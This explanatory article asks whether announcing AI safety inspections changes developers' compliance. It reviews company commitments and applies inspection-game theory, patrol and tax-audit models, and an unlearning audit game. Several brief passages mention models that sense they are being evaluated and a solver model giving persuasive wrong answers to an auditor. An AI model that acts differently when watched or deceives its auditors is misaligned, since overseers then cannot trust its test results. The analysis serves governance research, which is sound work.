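# Do announced inspections change compliance with AI safety commitments?

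## What is an announced inspection, and which AI safety commitments can be inspected?

In everyday speech, "announced inspection" can describe two quite different situations. A regulator might tell an AI company that auditors will pick a tenth of its model releases at random and check whether it ran the safety tests it had promised. The company can't tell which releases the auditors will pick, so it has some reason to run the tests on all of them. If the regulator instead tells a company that auditors will arrive on 1 March, the company knows when its records need to be in order and when nobody will be looking.

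An announced inspection is a check that the party being checked knows something about beforehand, and what it knows matters a great deal. The *inspector* carries out the check on the *inspectee*. In AI, the inspectee is a developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains large models. The inspector may be a government institute, an audit firm, a nonprofit testing group, or researchers who grade what companies publish. Inspectors check compliance with a *safety commitment*, which is a developer's public promise or legal duty to test, secure, report on or hold back its AI systems. An *audit* compares the developer's practices or records with a stated standard. An *evaluation* tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work.

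Outsiders can see little of this without help. *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (Computer Weekly, 2024) describes an open letter from current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about their systems' risks and the adequacy of their protections, but have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous hotline for employees and a board-level safety committee, both of which are internal channels.

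Inspections also miss violations. The *detection probability* is the chance that an inspection finds a violation that exists. Suppose auditors look at a tenth of releases and notice a skipped test half the time when they look. They would catch one skipped test in twenty. A company tempted to skip a test would care about that chance of being caught, not the announced share of releases inspected.

*Displacement* means moving a violation to a time, place or activity that the inspector will not inspect. A company that expects auditors on 1 March can put off a careless training run until 2 March. If it knows the auditors only look at public releases, it can use an untested model internally without releasing it. An inspector who counts only violations within the scope of the inspection would record either case as better compliance.

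### Five things an inspector can announce

An inspector who gives notice can reveal any of the following and keep the rest quiet:

1. That inspections will happen, and how often.
2. The date of a particular inspection.
3. The place or target: which model, data centre or team the inspectors will look at.
4. The test: the tasks they will set the model, or the checklist they will hold the records against.
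5. The consequence of a violation, which might be a fine, a published finding, a blocked release or nothing at all.

The frequency and the consequence together make up the *inspection policy*. An *announced policy* is one that the inspectee knows before it decides whether to comply, even if all the dates are secret. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration announced in a press release that it would make more use of unannounced inspections at foreign factories (cited in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). In the game theory of arms control, an announced policy can deter violations by itself if the inspector is committed to carrying it out. It is less clear whether the inspector should also announce the date, the target and the test.

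Real arrangements can make the timing of an inspection clearer than its target. In August 2026 the US government and the leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the framework, drawing on reports and people familiar with it. A developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, so a participating company knows roughly when the review will happen. It is less clear which models are covered. The framework reportedly applies to models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either phrase. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, and the presidential order behind it allows officials to classify the benchmarking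 that determines which models are covered.

In AI, the inspector is often the one waiting for notice. When the developer sets the date, the question of whether to reveal it to the developer doesn't arise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) gives examples. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological knowledge, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for the Astra model and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

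### What the companies have promised

A commitment can be inspected only if its wording is definite enough for a company to break it and breaking it would leave evidence. AI safety commitments vary a lot in both respects.

The oldest set of commitments dates from July 2023, when seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) lists these first signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI republished the full text. The companies promised to carry out internal and external *red-teaming* (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave or reveal a dangerous ability), share information about risks, protect unreleased *model weights* (the learned numbers that make up a model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised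 to provide ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on each significant new model, research societal risks, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

Anyone can check the public reports online. The companies committed to including the safety evaluations they had run, the model's significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing, so a missing report, or a missing part of one, is easy to spot. The commitment to secure model weights is also specific, since it includes restricting access to people whose jobs require it and running a programme to detect insider threats. But an inspector would have to go inside the company to look at access lists and logs. By contrast, it's hard to say what would violate the promise to help with society's greatest challenges.

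Where the 2023 commitments mention particular models, they cover only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. The promises of red-teaming and reports apply to public releases, so they would not cover a powerful model that a company used only internally. A company could therefore shift activity to internal models without breaking its commitments.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included most of the leading American companies, as well as Samsung, Mistral and China's Zhipu. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them.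 In the extreme, the companies commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep it below the thresholds.

This commitment covers more than the White House list, because it applies to decisions about training as well as release. It is also much harder to inspect, because an inspector would need to know which evaluation results the company had at the time, what its managers concluded from them, and whether training continued. The wording also leaves the judgement to the company, which is to proceed only if it assesses that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. An inspector with the records could show that a company ignored its own assessment or never made one. To show that the assessment was too optimistic, the inspector would have to do something closer to repeating the scientific work.

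The Seoul signatories promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risks and in checking that the company follows its safety framework. They did not promise to let inspectors in, so a company could keep its promise by publishing a statement that outsiders take no part.

The companies' own safety frameworks are a third kind of commitment, and in some ways the most inspectable, since each one gives a reviewer a written standard. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for having outsiders check whether a company follows its own framework, and names two companies, Anthropic and the Emirati group G42, that had already committed to commissioning such reviews. The public can see whether a framework exists and contains thresholds, and a reviewer with access could compare it with test logs, security settings and release sign-offs.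 However, a company can change its own framework, and could rewrite a rule it has broken so that it is no longer in violation. The Seoul text allows companies' approaches to evolve as long as they explain the changes publicly, so a reviewer has to establish which version applied when the company made the decision.

Statutory duties differ from all of these mainly in that breaking one is illegal. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a wave of US state laws that require developers to produce transparency plans and report critical incidents, and in Illinois to undergo safety audits. An official can tell at once whether a plan has arrived, but a failure to report an incident is harder to detect because the official must first learn that the incident happened.

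The most recent set is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It is voluntary. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and prevent them from hacking into systems;
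- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports of both.

The accord is unusual because the companies have promised inspection itself. An inspector could look for an auditor's contract, the auditor's findings, the minutes of the board committee and a record of repairs. But the announcement sets no frequency or penalty for the four layers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, so two companies could fulfil the same promise with assessments of very different rigour.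 Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord's text does have the gap she describes.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They would also "aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor without any audit having begun. The board review is an actual check with a deadline, but a committee of the company's own board would carry it out.

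### Disclosure, test scores and conduct

An announced inspection could change any of three outcomes at a company. *Disclosure* is what the company publishes or hands over, such as a model report, a safety framework or an incident notice. *Test scores* are the results of evaluations, such as how often a model refuses to help with a cyberattack. *Conduct* is what the company does, such as whether it ran the tests before the release, who can access the model's weights, and whether it stopped training when a model crossed a threshold. Treating a change in one of these as a change in another is usually a mistake.

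A company can disclose more without changing its conduct, either because it already followed the practice it now describes or because it describes a practice it barely follows. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposal for research standards, cites Vaughan's work on the normalisation of deviance to warn that well-meant compliance can become box-ticking, which preserves the form of a practice but gradually loses its substance. One of its remedies is to audit randomly selected documents, so that fabricating one becomes riskier as the chance of selection rises. It concedes that well-resourced actors may still invest in hollow but convincing paperwork.

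The inference also fails in the other direction. A company might greatly improve the security of its model weights and publish nothing about it, which the Seoul text permits where publication would increase risk. A company that starts reporting all its incidents will look worse for a while than one that reports none.

When companies disclose what they have done, they can still leave open why they did it and whether it worked. On the first anniversary of the 2023 commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the seven signatories what they had done. Six described red-teaming exercises, and several mentioned working with outside testers; Inflection declined to comment. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the replies, said it was not clear what the commitments had changed, or whether the companies would have taken the same steps anyway. He also wanted evidence that the steps worked. For example,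 Meta, Amazon and Anthropic had all mentioned working with Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, and he wanted specifics on how the work reduced the risk.

A test score can improve because the developer prepared the model for that particular test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under human control, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Unlike a factory, a model may also respond to signs that it is being inspected. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test them in contexts where the models believe nobody is watching. An inspector who kept the date secret from every employee of the company could therefore still, in effect, give the model notice.

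A score also doesn't measure compliance. A high score on a hacking test shows what a model can do, and no company has promised that its models will be weak. Under the Seoul commitments, a company would be in violation if it deployed that model, or developed it further, without bringing the risk below the threshold. If it kept its promise by shelving the model, the score would be the same.

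## Why can announcing an inspection policy deter violations?

Suppose a developer has promised to run safety tests before each release, and skipping them would let it release a few weeks sooner. An inspector can check the records afterwards, but each check costs money and may miss a skipped test. The inspector could keep secret how often it checks, or publish the rate and stick to it.

Game theorists have studied this choice since the 1960s using *inspection games*, which are mathematical models where one party checks whether another keeps a rule that it might gain by breaking. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, date the first phase of this work to roughly 1961 to 1968, when it focused on a nuclear test ban. Later models dealt with stolen nuclear material, tax returns and train tickets. The simplest version, with two players who have two options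 each, is enough to show how an announcement can change the inspectee's behavior.

### The inspection rate that deters

The developer gains b from an undetected violation, loses c if the inspector detects one, and gets zero if it complies. An inspection happens with probability p and, if there is a violation, detects it with probability β.

The inspector catches a violation with probability pβ. On average, a developer that violates can therefore expect

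(1 − pβ) × b − pβ × c = b − pβ(b + c).

The developer does better by complying once this falls below zero, which happens when p is higher than

p* = b / (β(b + c)).

For example, let b be 10, c be 30 and β be 0.5. Then p* is 10 / (0.5 × 40), or 50%. An inspector that checks more than half of all releases makes skipping the tests a losing bet, even though each check has only an even chance of noticing. (The units are arbitrary. Only the ratio between b and c matters.)

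Since p can't be higher than 1, an inspector can deter the developer only if β is at least b/(b + c), which is 25% here. If inspections found only one violation in five (β = 0.2), a developer inspected at every release would still expect to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 from violating. The inspector would then need better inspections or a heavier penalty, rather than more inspections.

These conditions are hard to meet. Auditors who catch one skipped test in twenty, as in the earlier example, deter a developer only if it would lose at least 19 times as much from being caught as it would gain from an undetected violation. If the developer loses nothing when caught, c is zero and the threshold for β rises to 1, so no inspection rate can make violating worse than complying. The White House accord sets no penalty, so for its signatories c would have to come from another source, such as bad publicity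 or lost customers.

### Keeping the rate secret

Suppose the inspector also loses 4 from an inspection, 100 from an undetected violation and 20 from a detected violation. The table gives the average payoffs for each combination of choices, with the inspector's first.

| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | −4, 0 | −64, −10 |
| **Inspector stays away** | 0, 0 | −100, 10 |

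The −64 combines the cost of the inspection with the expected loss from an even chance of losing 20 or 100. The developer's −10 is the expected payoff from an even chance of losing 30 or gaining 10.

In *simultaneous* play, each side chooses without knowing what the other has chosen, even if the two choices happen on different days. If the inspector and developer play this way, no pair of definite choices is stable. If the developer were sure to comply, the inspector would stay away to save its 4. If the inspector were sure to stay away, the developer would violate. The inspector would then want to inspect, which would make the developer want to comply.

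The game does have a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies such that neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. In this equilibrium, both sides are unpredictable. The inspector inspects exactly 50% of the time, because at any other rate the developer would clearly prefer either complying or violating. The developer violates just often enough that the inspector does equally well by inspecting or not inspecting. When there is a violation, an inspection reduces the inspector's average loss by 40, from 100 to 60. The inspection itself adds 4 to the inspector's loss, so it breaks even when the chance of a violation is 10%.

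So the developer violates 10% of the time. (The 10% can also be read as the share of violators among many similar developers.) The inspector's expected payoff is −10 and the developer's is zero.

### Why a heavier penalty may not help

If lawmakers triple the penalty in this game, raising c from 30 to 90, the developer still violates 10% of the time, but the inspection rate falls from 50% to 20%.

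In this game, tripling the developer's penalty would not change the violation rate, because that rate has to keep the *inspector* undecided about whether to inspect. The rate is 4/40, the cost of an inspection divided by what an inspection saves when there is a violation, so halving the cost would halve the rate. A heavier penalty would deter the developer if the inspector kept inspecting half the time. But the inspector has no reason to inspect a deterred developer, so it inspects less often until violating is worth considering again. The inspector's expected payoff also stays at −10.

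The same thing happens when both players are AI models. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which a "solver" model answers a question and may have an incentive to give a persuasive wrong answer, while an "auditor" model decides whether to check it. At equilibrium, how often the solver behaves well depends only on the auditor's payoffs. There, punishing the solver more harshly only makes the auditor check less often.

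However, the paradox depends on who receives the penalty. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, models ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, where the transport association keeps the fines. At equilibrium, the share of passengers who don't pay equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves fare-dodging. Fine revenue gives the association a reason to keep checking when few passengers cheat. An inspector of AI companies with a fixed budget would not have that reason if the fines went to the treasury.

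### Announcing the rate first

Suppose instead that the inspector announces that it will audit a random 51% of releases and that it cannot back out. The developer now knows p before it decides. If it violates, its expected payoff is 10 − 0.51 × 0.5 × 40 = −0.2. Complying gives it zero, so it complies. The inspector pays for inspections on 51% of releases and suffers no violations, so its expected payoff is about −2 instead of −10.

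The inspector inspects almost exactly as often as before, when it kept the rate secret and inspected 50% of the time. But now the developer can see the rate, and the inspector can't lower it when the developer complies. If the inspector could lower it, the two would be back in the simultaneous game.

Heavier penalties are also useful again, because they make deterrence cheaper. If c is 90, the inspector can get full compliance by announcing a rate just above 20%, at a cost of about 0.8. The heavier penalty still doesn't change the violation rate, which is already zero.

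*Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* (Kilgour and Brams, 1992) compares two games between an inspector and an inspectee under an arms-control treaty. The players move simultaneously in one game, and the inspector moves first in the other, which is called *sequential*. In both games, an inspection can fail to detect a violation. The simultaneous game has three possible equilibria, depending on the payoffs, and the inspectee isn't certain to comply in any of them.

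The game in the table also has three possible outcomes if we allow its numbers to vary:

- If an inspection costs more than it would save even when a violation is certain, the inspector never inspects and the developer always violates.
- If an inspection is worth its cost but β is below the threshold, the developer violates even though it expects an inspection, and the inspector inspects anyway to limit the damage.
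- Otherwise both sides randomise, as in the worked example.

Certain compliance is missing from the list because an inspector that was sure of it wouldn't pay for inspections.

Kilgour and Brams find that, in the sequential game, the inspector can deter violations with certainty by announcing an inspection strategy and credibly committing to it. This works only if the detection probability is above a threshold, which is 25% in the worked example. Below the threshold, an announcement doesn't deter violations because no inspection rate would.

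They also find that the sequential equilibrium is in general *Pareto-superior* to the simultaneous one, meaning that at least one side is better off and neither is worse off, and they describe benefits for both sides. This suggests that an inspectee might welcome the announcement. In the worked example, though, only the inspector gains. Its payoff rises from −10 to −2, while the developer's expected payoff is zero in both games, so the developer has no reason to oppose the policy or campaign for it.

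With other numbers, the developer would object to an announced policy. If an inspection cost 50, an inspector who kept its policy secret would never find inspecting worthwhile, so the developer would violate every time and gain 10. Committing to inspect 51% of the time would cut the inspector's expected loss from 100 to about 26, and the developer would lose its gain of 10. A company that currently expects no inspections is in the same position as this developer, so its resistance to an announced policy wouldn't show that the policy was badly designed.

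### Where inspector leadership comes from

Kilgour and Brams's sequential game is a case of *inspector leadership*, in which the inspector first announces a policy and then has to carry it out. The idea predates their paper, and von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, traces it to the mathematician Michael Maschler. Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector could commit to essentially the same random inspections it would have used in secret and get compliance in return.

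At an inspection rate of exactly p*, the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating. Maschler assumed that it would then do what suits the inspector, which is to comply. He also noted that an inspector who doubts this can remove the indifference by inspecting very slightly more often, with almost no extra effort. That's why the rate in the worked example is just above 50%.

The inspector gets to be the leader because, as von Stengel points out, an inspectee is obliged to act legally and so can't openly declare that it will violate. The developer in the example can't publish a policy of skipping one safety test in ten. This holds even in games where the inspectee would also like to commit itself.

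Later work made leadership a standard part of the theory and extended it to imperfect tests. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes leadership as a natural fit for inspection problems. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992), the inspector announces a whole test procedure in advance, including which observations will trigger an alarm. The paper reports that various international safeguards systems already worked on this principle.

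Announcing an inspection procedure is useful partly because inspections can raise false alarms. Avenhaus analyses a game where inspections are free but a false alarm hurts both sides. Without false alarms, free inspections that were good enough at finding violations could secure compliance without any announcement. When false alarms are possible, an inspector that was sure of compliance would rather not inspect, so the inspected party again violates at random.

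Avenhaus then lets the inspector announce how sensitive its alarm will be. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer violations but produces more false accusations. The inspector does best by announcing the least sensitive alarm that still makes complying as good as violating for the inspectee, who then complies. For an AI auditor, this would mean publishing how much missing or inconsistent test data counts as a failure. The next section discusses whether the auditor should also publish the tests themselves.

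### When the inspections run out

In the games so far, each side chooses once. Real inspectors often have a fixed number of visits to spread over a period, and the inspectee can count them. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed this situation in 1962 for an inspectee planning a single violation. Von Stengel extends the model to several violations with different rewards, where the game ends if a violation is detected. One of his examples is a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the last theft may be worth the most because it completes a bomb.

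Von Stengel proves that if the inspector can commit to its random schedule, the inspectee complies as long as inspections remain. Once they are used up, the inspectee violates in each remaining period until it has carried out all its intended violations.

Suppose, for example, that an auditor can inspect in only one of a year's four quarters, and the developer is considering one violation. As before, the penalty is three times the gain. For simplicity, suppose also that an inspection always finds a violation committed in the same quarter. Von Stengel's formula then gives a 1/7 chance of an inspection in each of the first three quarters and a 4/7 chance in the last.

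If the developer violates in the first quarter, it gains 1 with probability 6/7 and loses 3 with probability 1/7, for an average gain of 3/7. It can instead comply until the inspection is over and then violate. This gains it 1 if the inspection falls in the first three quarters, which also has probability 3/7. Waiting is as good as violating immediately, so the developer waits. The auditor's records will show full compliance, but there is a 3/7 chance that the developer violates after the inspection.

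The announcement still helps the auditor. Suppose a detected violation is a fifth as bad for the auditor as an undetected one, as in the main example. Commitment then reduces its expected loss from 79% to 43% of the loss from one undetected violation. So the leadership result holds in the repeated game, but full compliance doesn't, because some violations move to the period after the last visit. This displacement in time happens even though the auditor never reveals a date in advance.

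Von Stengel mentions that a treaty could fix the overall *frequency* of inspections, using a public randomising device, instead of their number. If the chance of an inspection next month stays the same however many there have been, the inspectee never reaches a point where it knows it won't be inspected. An AI developer that hires an auditor for one review a year has the fixed-number problem, which it would avoid if the auditor instead drew releases at random throughout the year.

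Von Stengel shows that in the repeated game, the inspector's best schedule depends only on how many periods and inspections are left, as long as the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the inspectee would have gained from it. An inspector usually doesn't know how many violations succeeded in the periods it didn't inspect, but under this condition it can still work out and announce its best schedule.

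### An AI example: deleting personal data from trained models

Data protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask a company to delete their personal data. Deleting the stored copy doesn't remove the data's influence on models the company has already trained. *Machine unlearning* techniques remove or limit that influence without retraining the model from scratch. Unlearning tends to make the model worse, which gives the company a reason to skip it or do it only partly, and outsiders can't easily tell if it does. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model this as an inspection game and ask whether the auditor should disclose how much it will test.

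In the paper, the operator (the company that runs the model) chooses how thoroughly the model unlearns data that people want removed, measured by a number ε (epsilon). A small ε means the model is statistically hard to distinguish from one that never saw the data, and an infinite ε means the operator ignores the removal requests. The loss in the model's performance is proportional to 1/ε, so halving ε doubles the loss. The loss also rises with the square of the share of training data that people want removed.

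The auditor chooses m, the number of tests to run on the model, each at a fixed cost. If we ignore false alarms, its chance of detecting incomplete deletion is 1 − e^(−mε), where ε is larger when the operator deletes less thoroughly. The detection probability was constant in the earlier game, but here it rises with both m and ε. If the model fails any test, the operator pays a fine and has to redo the deletion to a minimum standard. The auditor's payoff is a weighted mix of its net revenue (fines minus testing costs) and how thoroughly the operator deletes.

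When the auditor keeps the number of tests, m, secret, the operator has to guess it. The operator chooses ε without seeing m, so the auditor can't influence ε by running more tests. The auditor therefore sets m to maximise fines minus costs, and the part of its payoff that concerns people's privacy doesn't affect its decision.

When the auditor discloses the number of tests m first, more tests lead the operator to delete more thoroughly, and the auditor can take this into account when choosing m. Disclosure can't leave the auditor worse off, because it could always announce the number of tests it would have run in secret, and the operator would respond with the same ε as before. Lin and colleagues prove that the auditor's total payoff is always higher with disclosure.

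But disclosure can raise the auditor's payoff and still worsen compliance. Lin and colleagues also prove that if the auditor puts enough weight on revenue relative to deletion, disclosure leads to fewer tests and less thorough deletion. Such an auditor benefits from committing to fewer tests because it saves testing costs and can also collect more fines, since sloppier deletion is easier to catch. An auditor that puts enough weight on deletion will instead announce more tests than it would have run in secret.

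This weaker compliance seems to occur in the paper's own simulations, which give the two goals equal weight. With a fine of 20, a cost of 1 per test and a request to delete 5% of the training data, solving the model's equations gives about seven tests when the auditor keeps the number secret and four or five when it announces the number. Announcing it raises the operator's ε from about 0.14 to about 0.17, which means that the operator deletes less thoroughly. Revenue matters far more than ε with these numbers, despite the equal weights, because the two are in different units.

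The auditor in this model keeps the fines, as the ticket inspectors in Munich do, and the penalty paradox again disappears. In the simulations with secret auditing, a larger fine made the operator delete more thoroughly, but the improvement levelled off once the fine exceeded about twice the cost of a test.

The paper's most prominent figures compare disclosed auditing with a benchmark scheme, in which the auditor sets the number of tests from the estimated risk and the cost, without considering how the operator will react. The paper reports that disclosed auditing raises the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% and the operator's by up to 75% relative to this benchmark. Most of the operator's gain comes from dropping the benchmark scheme, since strategic auditing in secret already raises its payoff by up to 72%. Compared with secret auditing, disclosure raises the auditor's payoff by up to 563%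 and the operator's by up to 41%. All these figures are maximums, and a percentage change in a payoff that mixes money with ε doesn't correspond to anything a regulator could measure.

The simulations use a very small model, a handwritten-digit classifier with 7,850 parameters trained on 1,000 images. They check that the model's performance falls roughly as the theory assumes when the operator unlearns more thoroughly. They involve no real auditor or company, so they are not evidence about how companies behave.

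Lin and colleagues conclude that regulators should reconsider undisclosed and unannounced audits, and cite unannounced visits by European data protection authorities as examples of current practice. Their model supports only part of this conclusion, because the auditor in it announces the number of tests and the model does not include dates. A regulator could publish how intensively it tests and still arrive without warning.

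### Known payoffs, rational calculation and a binding announcement

The announced rate works because the inspector knows enough about the inspectee to find p*, which requires b, c and β. A regulator might know the fine, but it would have to guess how much a company gains by releasing a model three weeks early, or how much reputational damage the company expects. The company's belief about β also matters, because a company that thinks auditors are easier to fool than they are will act on that belief.

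Announcing an inspection rate that is too low is much worse than announcing one that is too high, because in this model the inspectee switches from always complying to always violating if the rate is even slightly below what is needed to deter it. Suppose the inspector in the main example announces 51%, but the developer's gain from an undetected violation is 20 instead of 10. The deterring rate is then 80%. At 51%, the developer expects about 7 from violating, so it violates every time, and the inspector expects about −82. That is far worse than the −10 the inspector would get by announcing nothing if its estimate of the gain were right.

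Inspecting too often hurts the inspector less than inspecting too rarely. Even checking every release would give the inspector an expected payoff of −4 in the example. An inspector that isn't sure of the payoffs should therefore announce a rate well above its best estimate of p*, if it has the budget. A high rate may be hard to sustain in AI, where a serious evaluation can take weeks of specialist work. The advice also fails if β is too low, because then even a rate of 100% doesn't deter violations.

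The argument also treats the inspectee as a single person who compares average payoffs. A developer is an organisation, and the employee who skips a test to meet a deadline may not be the one who suffers if the auditor finds out. Some violations are also unintentional. Avenhaus mentions passengers who have left their monthly tickets at home, and a lab could lose its test logs or misconfigure an evaluation. A credible threat might make the lab more careful, but the game doesn't include taking more care as an option.

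Even players that respond to incentives may not respond as the equilibrium requires. The AI models in Agarwal and colleagues' game adjust gradually during training, and players that learn this way don't generally settle into the game's equilibrium. The researchers therefore keep changing the rewards as the models learn. A company facing a new inspection regime might also learn by trial and error, in which case its first few inspections could matter more than the published inspection rate.

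Finally, the announcement has to be binding, because the inspector has an incentive to break it. If the policy works, every inspection costs 4 and finds nothing. The inspector in the example could save about 2 per release by quietly stopping, and nobody would notice for a while. A developer that expects this will ignore the announcement and start violating some of the time. Von Stengel proposes a "roulette wheel" or another randomising device whose odds the inspectee can verify. For AI audits, this could be a public draw of the releases to be examined. The draw would bind the auditor only if the auditor also had the staff, money and access to audit whichever releases came up. A later section covers why an AI inspector might lack these.

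## Should the inspector also reveal when, where and what will be inspected?

An auditor that has announced how often it will inspect a developer should sometimes also reveal which releases it will examine, on what day and with what questions. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) shows why, using police patrols as an example. Drivers who know which stretch of road will be patrolled can be expected to slow down there and speed everywhere else, which is a reason to keep patrols secret. But if there are too few police to make speeding too risky to be worthwhile across the whole road network, secrecy deters nobody, while publishing their positions at least protects the patrolled stretch.

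### Naming the patrolled roads

*Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, sets out the model. There are Z miles of road and G police officers, each of whom can patrol one mile. A driver who speeds on a mile gains V, but pays a fine of K if an officer is patrolling it.

If the police keep their positions secret, the driver meets an officer on any given mile with probability G/Z, so the expected fine is KG/Z. Every mile looks the same, so the driver speeds either on all of them or on none. If the police publish their positions, the driver speeds on the Z − G unpatrolled miles and obeys the limit on the G patrolled miles as long as the fine is larger than the gain from speeding.

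The best policy depends on how large the gain from speeding is:

- If V < KG/Z, the police should keep their positions secret. Nobody speeds anywhere, whereas publishing would give up every unpatrolled mile.
- If KG/Z < V < K, they should publish. Secrecy would deter nobody, and publishing secures G miles.
- If V > K, neither policy works, because drivers would rather pay the fine than slow down.

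For example, suppose there are 100 miles of road, each officer covers one mile, speeding is worth $10 a mile to drivers and the fine is $200. Secret patrols then deter speeding only if there are more than five officers. With four, the expected fine is $8 a mile and drivers speed on all 100 miles, so publishing the officers' positions would make drivers obey the limit on four more miles. With six, the expected fine is $12 a mile and drivers obey the limit everywhere if the positions are secret, so publishing them would lead drivers to speed on 94 miles.

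So police who aren't sure what drivers gain from speeding should lean towards secrecy, because announcing the positions gains very little when it is the right choice and loses a lot when it isn't. With six officers, publishing their positions secures six miles for certain, but secrecy does better on average if there is even a 7% chance that random patrols would deter everyone.

Lazear applies the same model to tax returns, where the authority can announce which deductions it will audit. When auditors are scarce, announcing the items to be audited makes people pay the tax on them. If the items are secret, people cheat on everything, but the authority collects penalties on the items it audits, and these exceed the tax. An authority that wants revenue will therefore prefer secrecy, even though it deters nobody.

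### Concentrating inspections on an announced group

The police don't need to put an officer on every announced mile, because drivers would also slow down if the chance of meeting one were high enough. An inspector can likewise announce a group and choose targets within it at random. Lando and Shavell (2002) explain this with another tax example in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*.

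A taxpayer gains $100 by falsely claiming a deduction and pays $1,000 if an audit finds it. The authority has enough staff to audit 6% of taxpayers. If it spreads the audits evenly, the expected penalty is $60, so everyone cheats. Suppose it announces instead that it will audit 12% of taxpayers whose surnames begin with A to M, and nobody else. The expected penalty for that half is $120, so they stop cheating. The other half were already cheating, so ignoring them doesn't reduce compliance.

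The authority doesn't need a rate as high as 12%. Any rate above 10% makes cheating unprofitable on average, so at just over 10% the same staff could deter almost 60% of taxpayers.

The advantage disappears if auditing everyone at the same rate already deters cheating. With enough staff to audit 11% of all taxpayers, the expected penalty is $110 and nobody cheats. Moving all the audits to the A-to-M half would double the expected penalty for people who were already honest, and everyone from N to Z would start cheating.

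Lando and Shavell also analyse the case where people gain different amounts from cheating. They find the inspection rate at which each unit of enforcement is most effective. If the inspector doesn't have the resources to apply that rate to everyone, it should apply it to as large a group as it can and ignore the rest. If it has more than enough, it should inspect everyone, though it may still be best to use two different rates, and it never needs more than two.

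The same approach would help the auditor in the previous section, which had to inspect more than 50% of releases to deter the developer from skipping tests. Suppose the auditor has staff for only 20 inspections per 100 releases. If it spreads them evenly over all 100, the inspection rate is 20%, which is too low to deter the developer. If it names the 20 releases it will inspect, the developer runs the tests on only those 20. But if it names 39 releases and inspects 20 of them at random, the inspection rate within that group is 51%, and the developer runs the tests on all 39.

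This works only if the developer can't easily move a violation out of the group. Taxpayers won't change their surnames to avoid an audit, but drivers can take another road if one is convenient. Similarly, if the auditor announced that it would sample only releases from the first half of the year, the developer could hold back an untested model until July. The developer also has to know which group is the target. If the auditor concentrates its inspections in secret, a developer can only assume that all its releases face the average rate, and the effect is the same as spreading the inspections evenly.

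Lando and Shavell add that focusing has no advantage if the inspector can buy more inspections at a constant price. If it's worth paying for enough inspections to deter one group, it's worth doing the same for every similar group. Focusing therefore suits inspectors that can't expand quickly, for example because they have to train new staff.

### Announced crackdowns on Belgian highways

Police often change the group they target from week to week. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, study crackdowns in which the police pick an arbitrary group for heavy monitoring and tell its members beforehand. They show that a crackdown can reduce crime even if everybody knows the true odds. Some criminologists had instead explained crackdowns as a bluff that makes people overestimate their risk after the police have gone.

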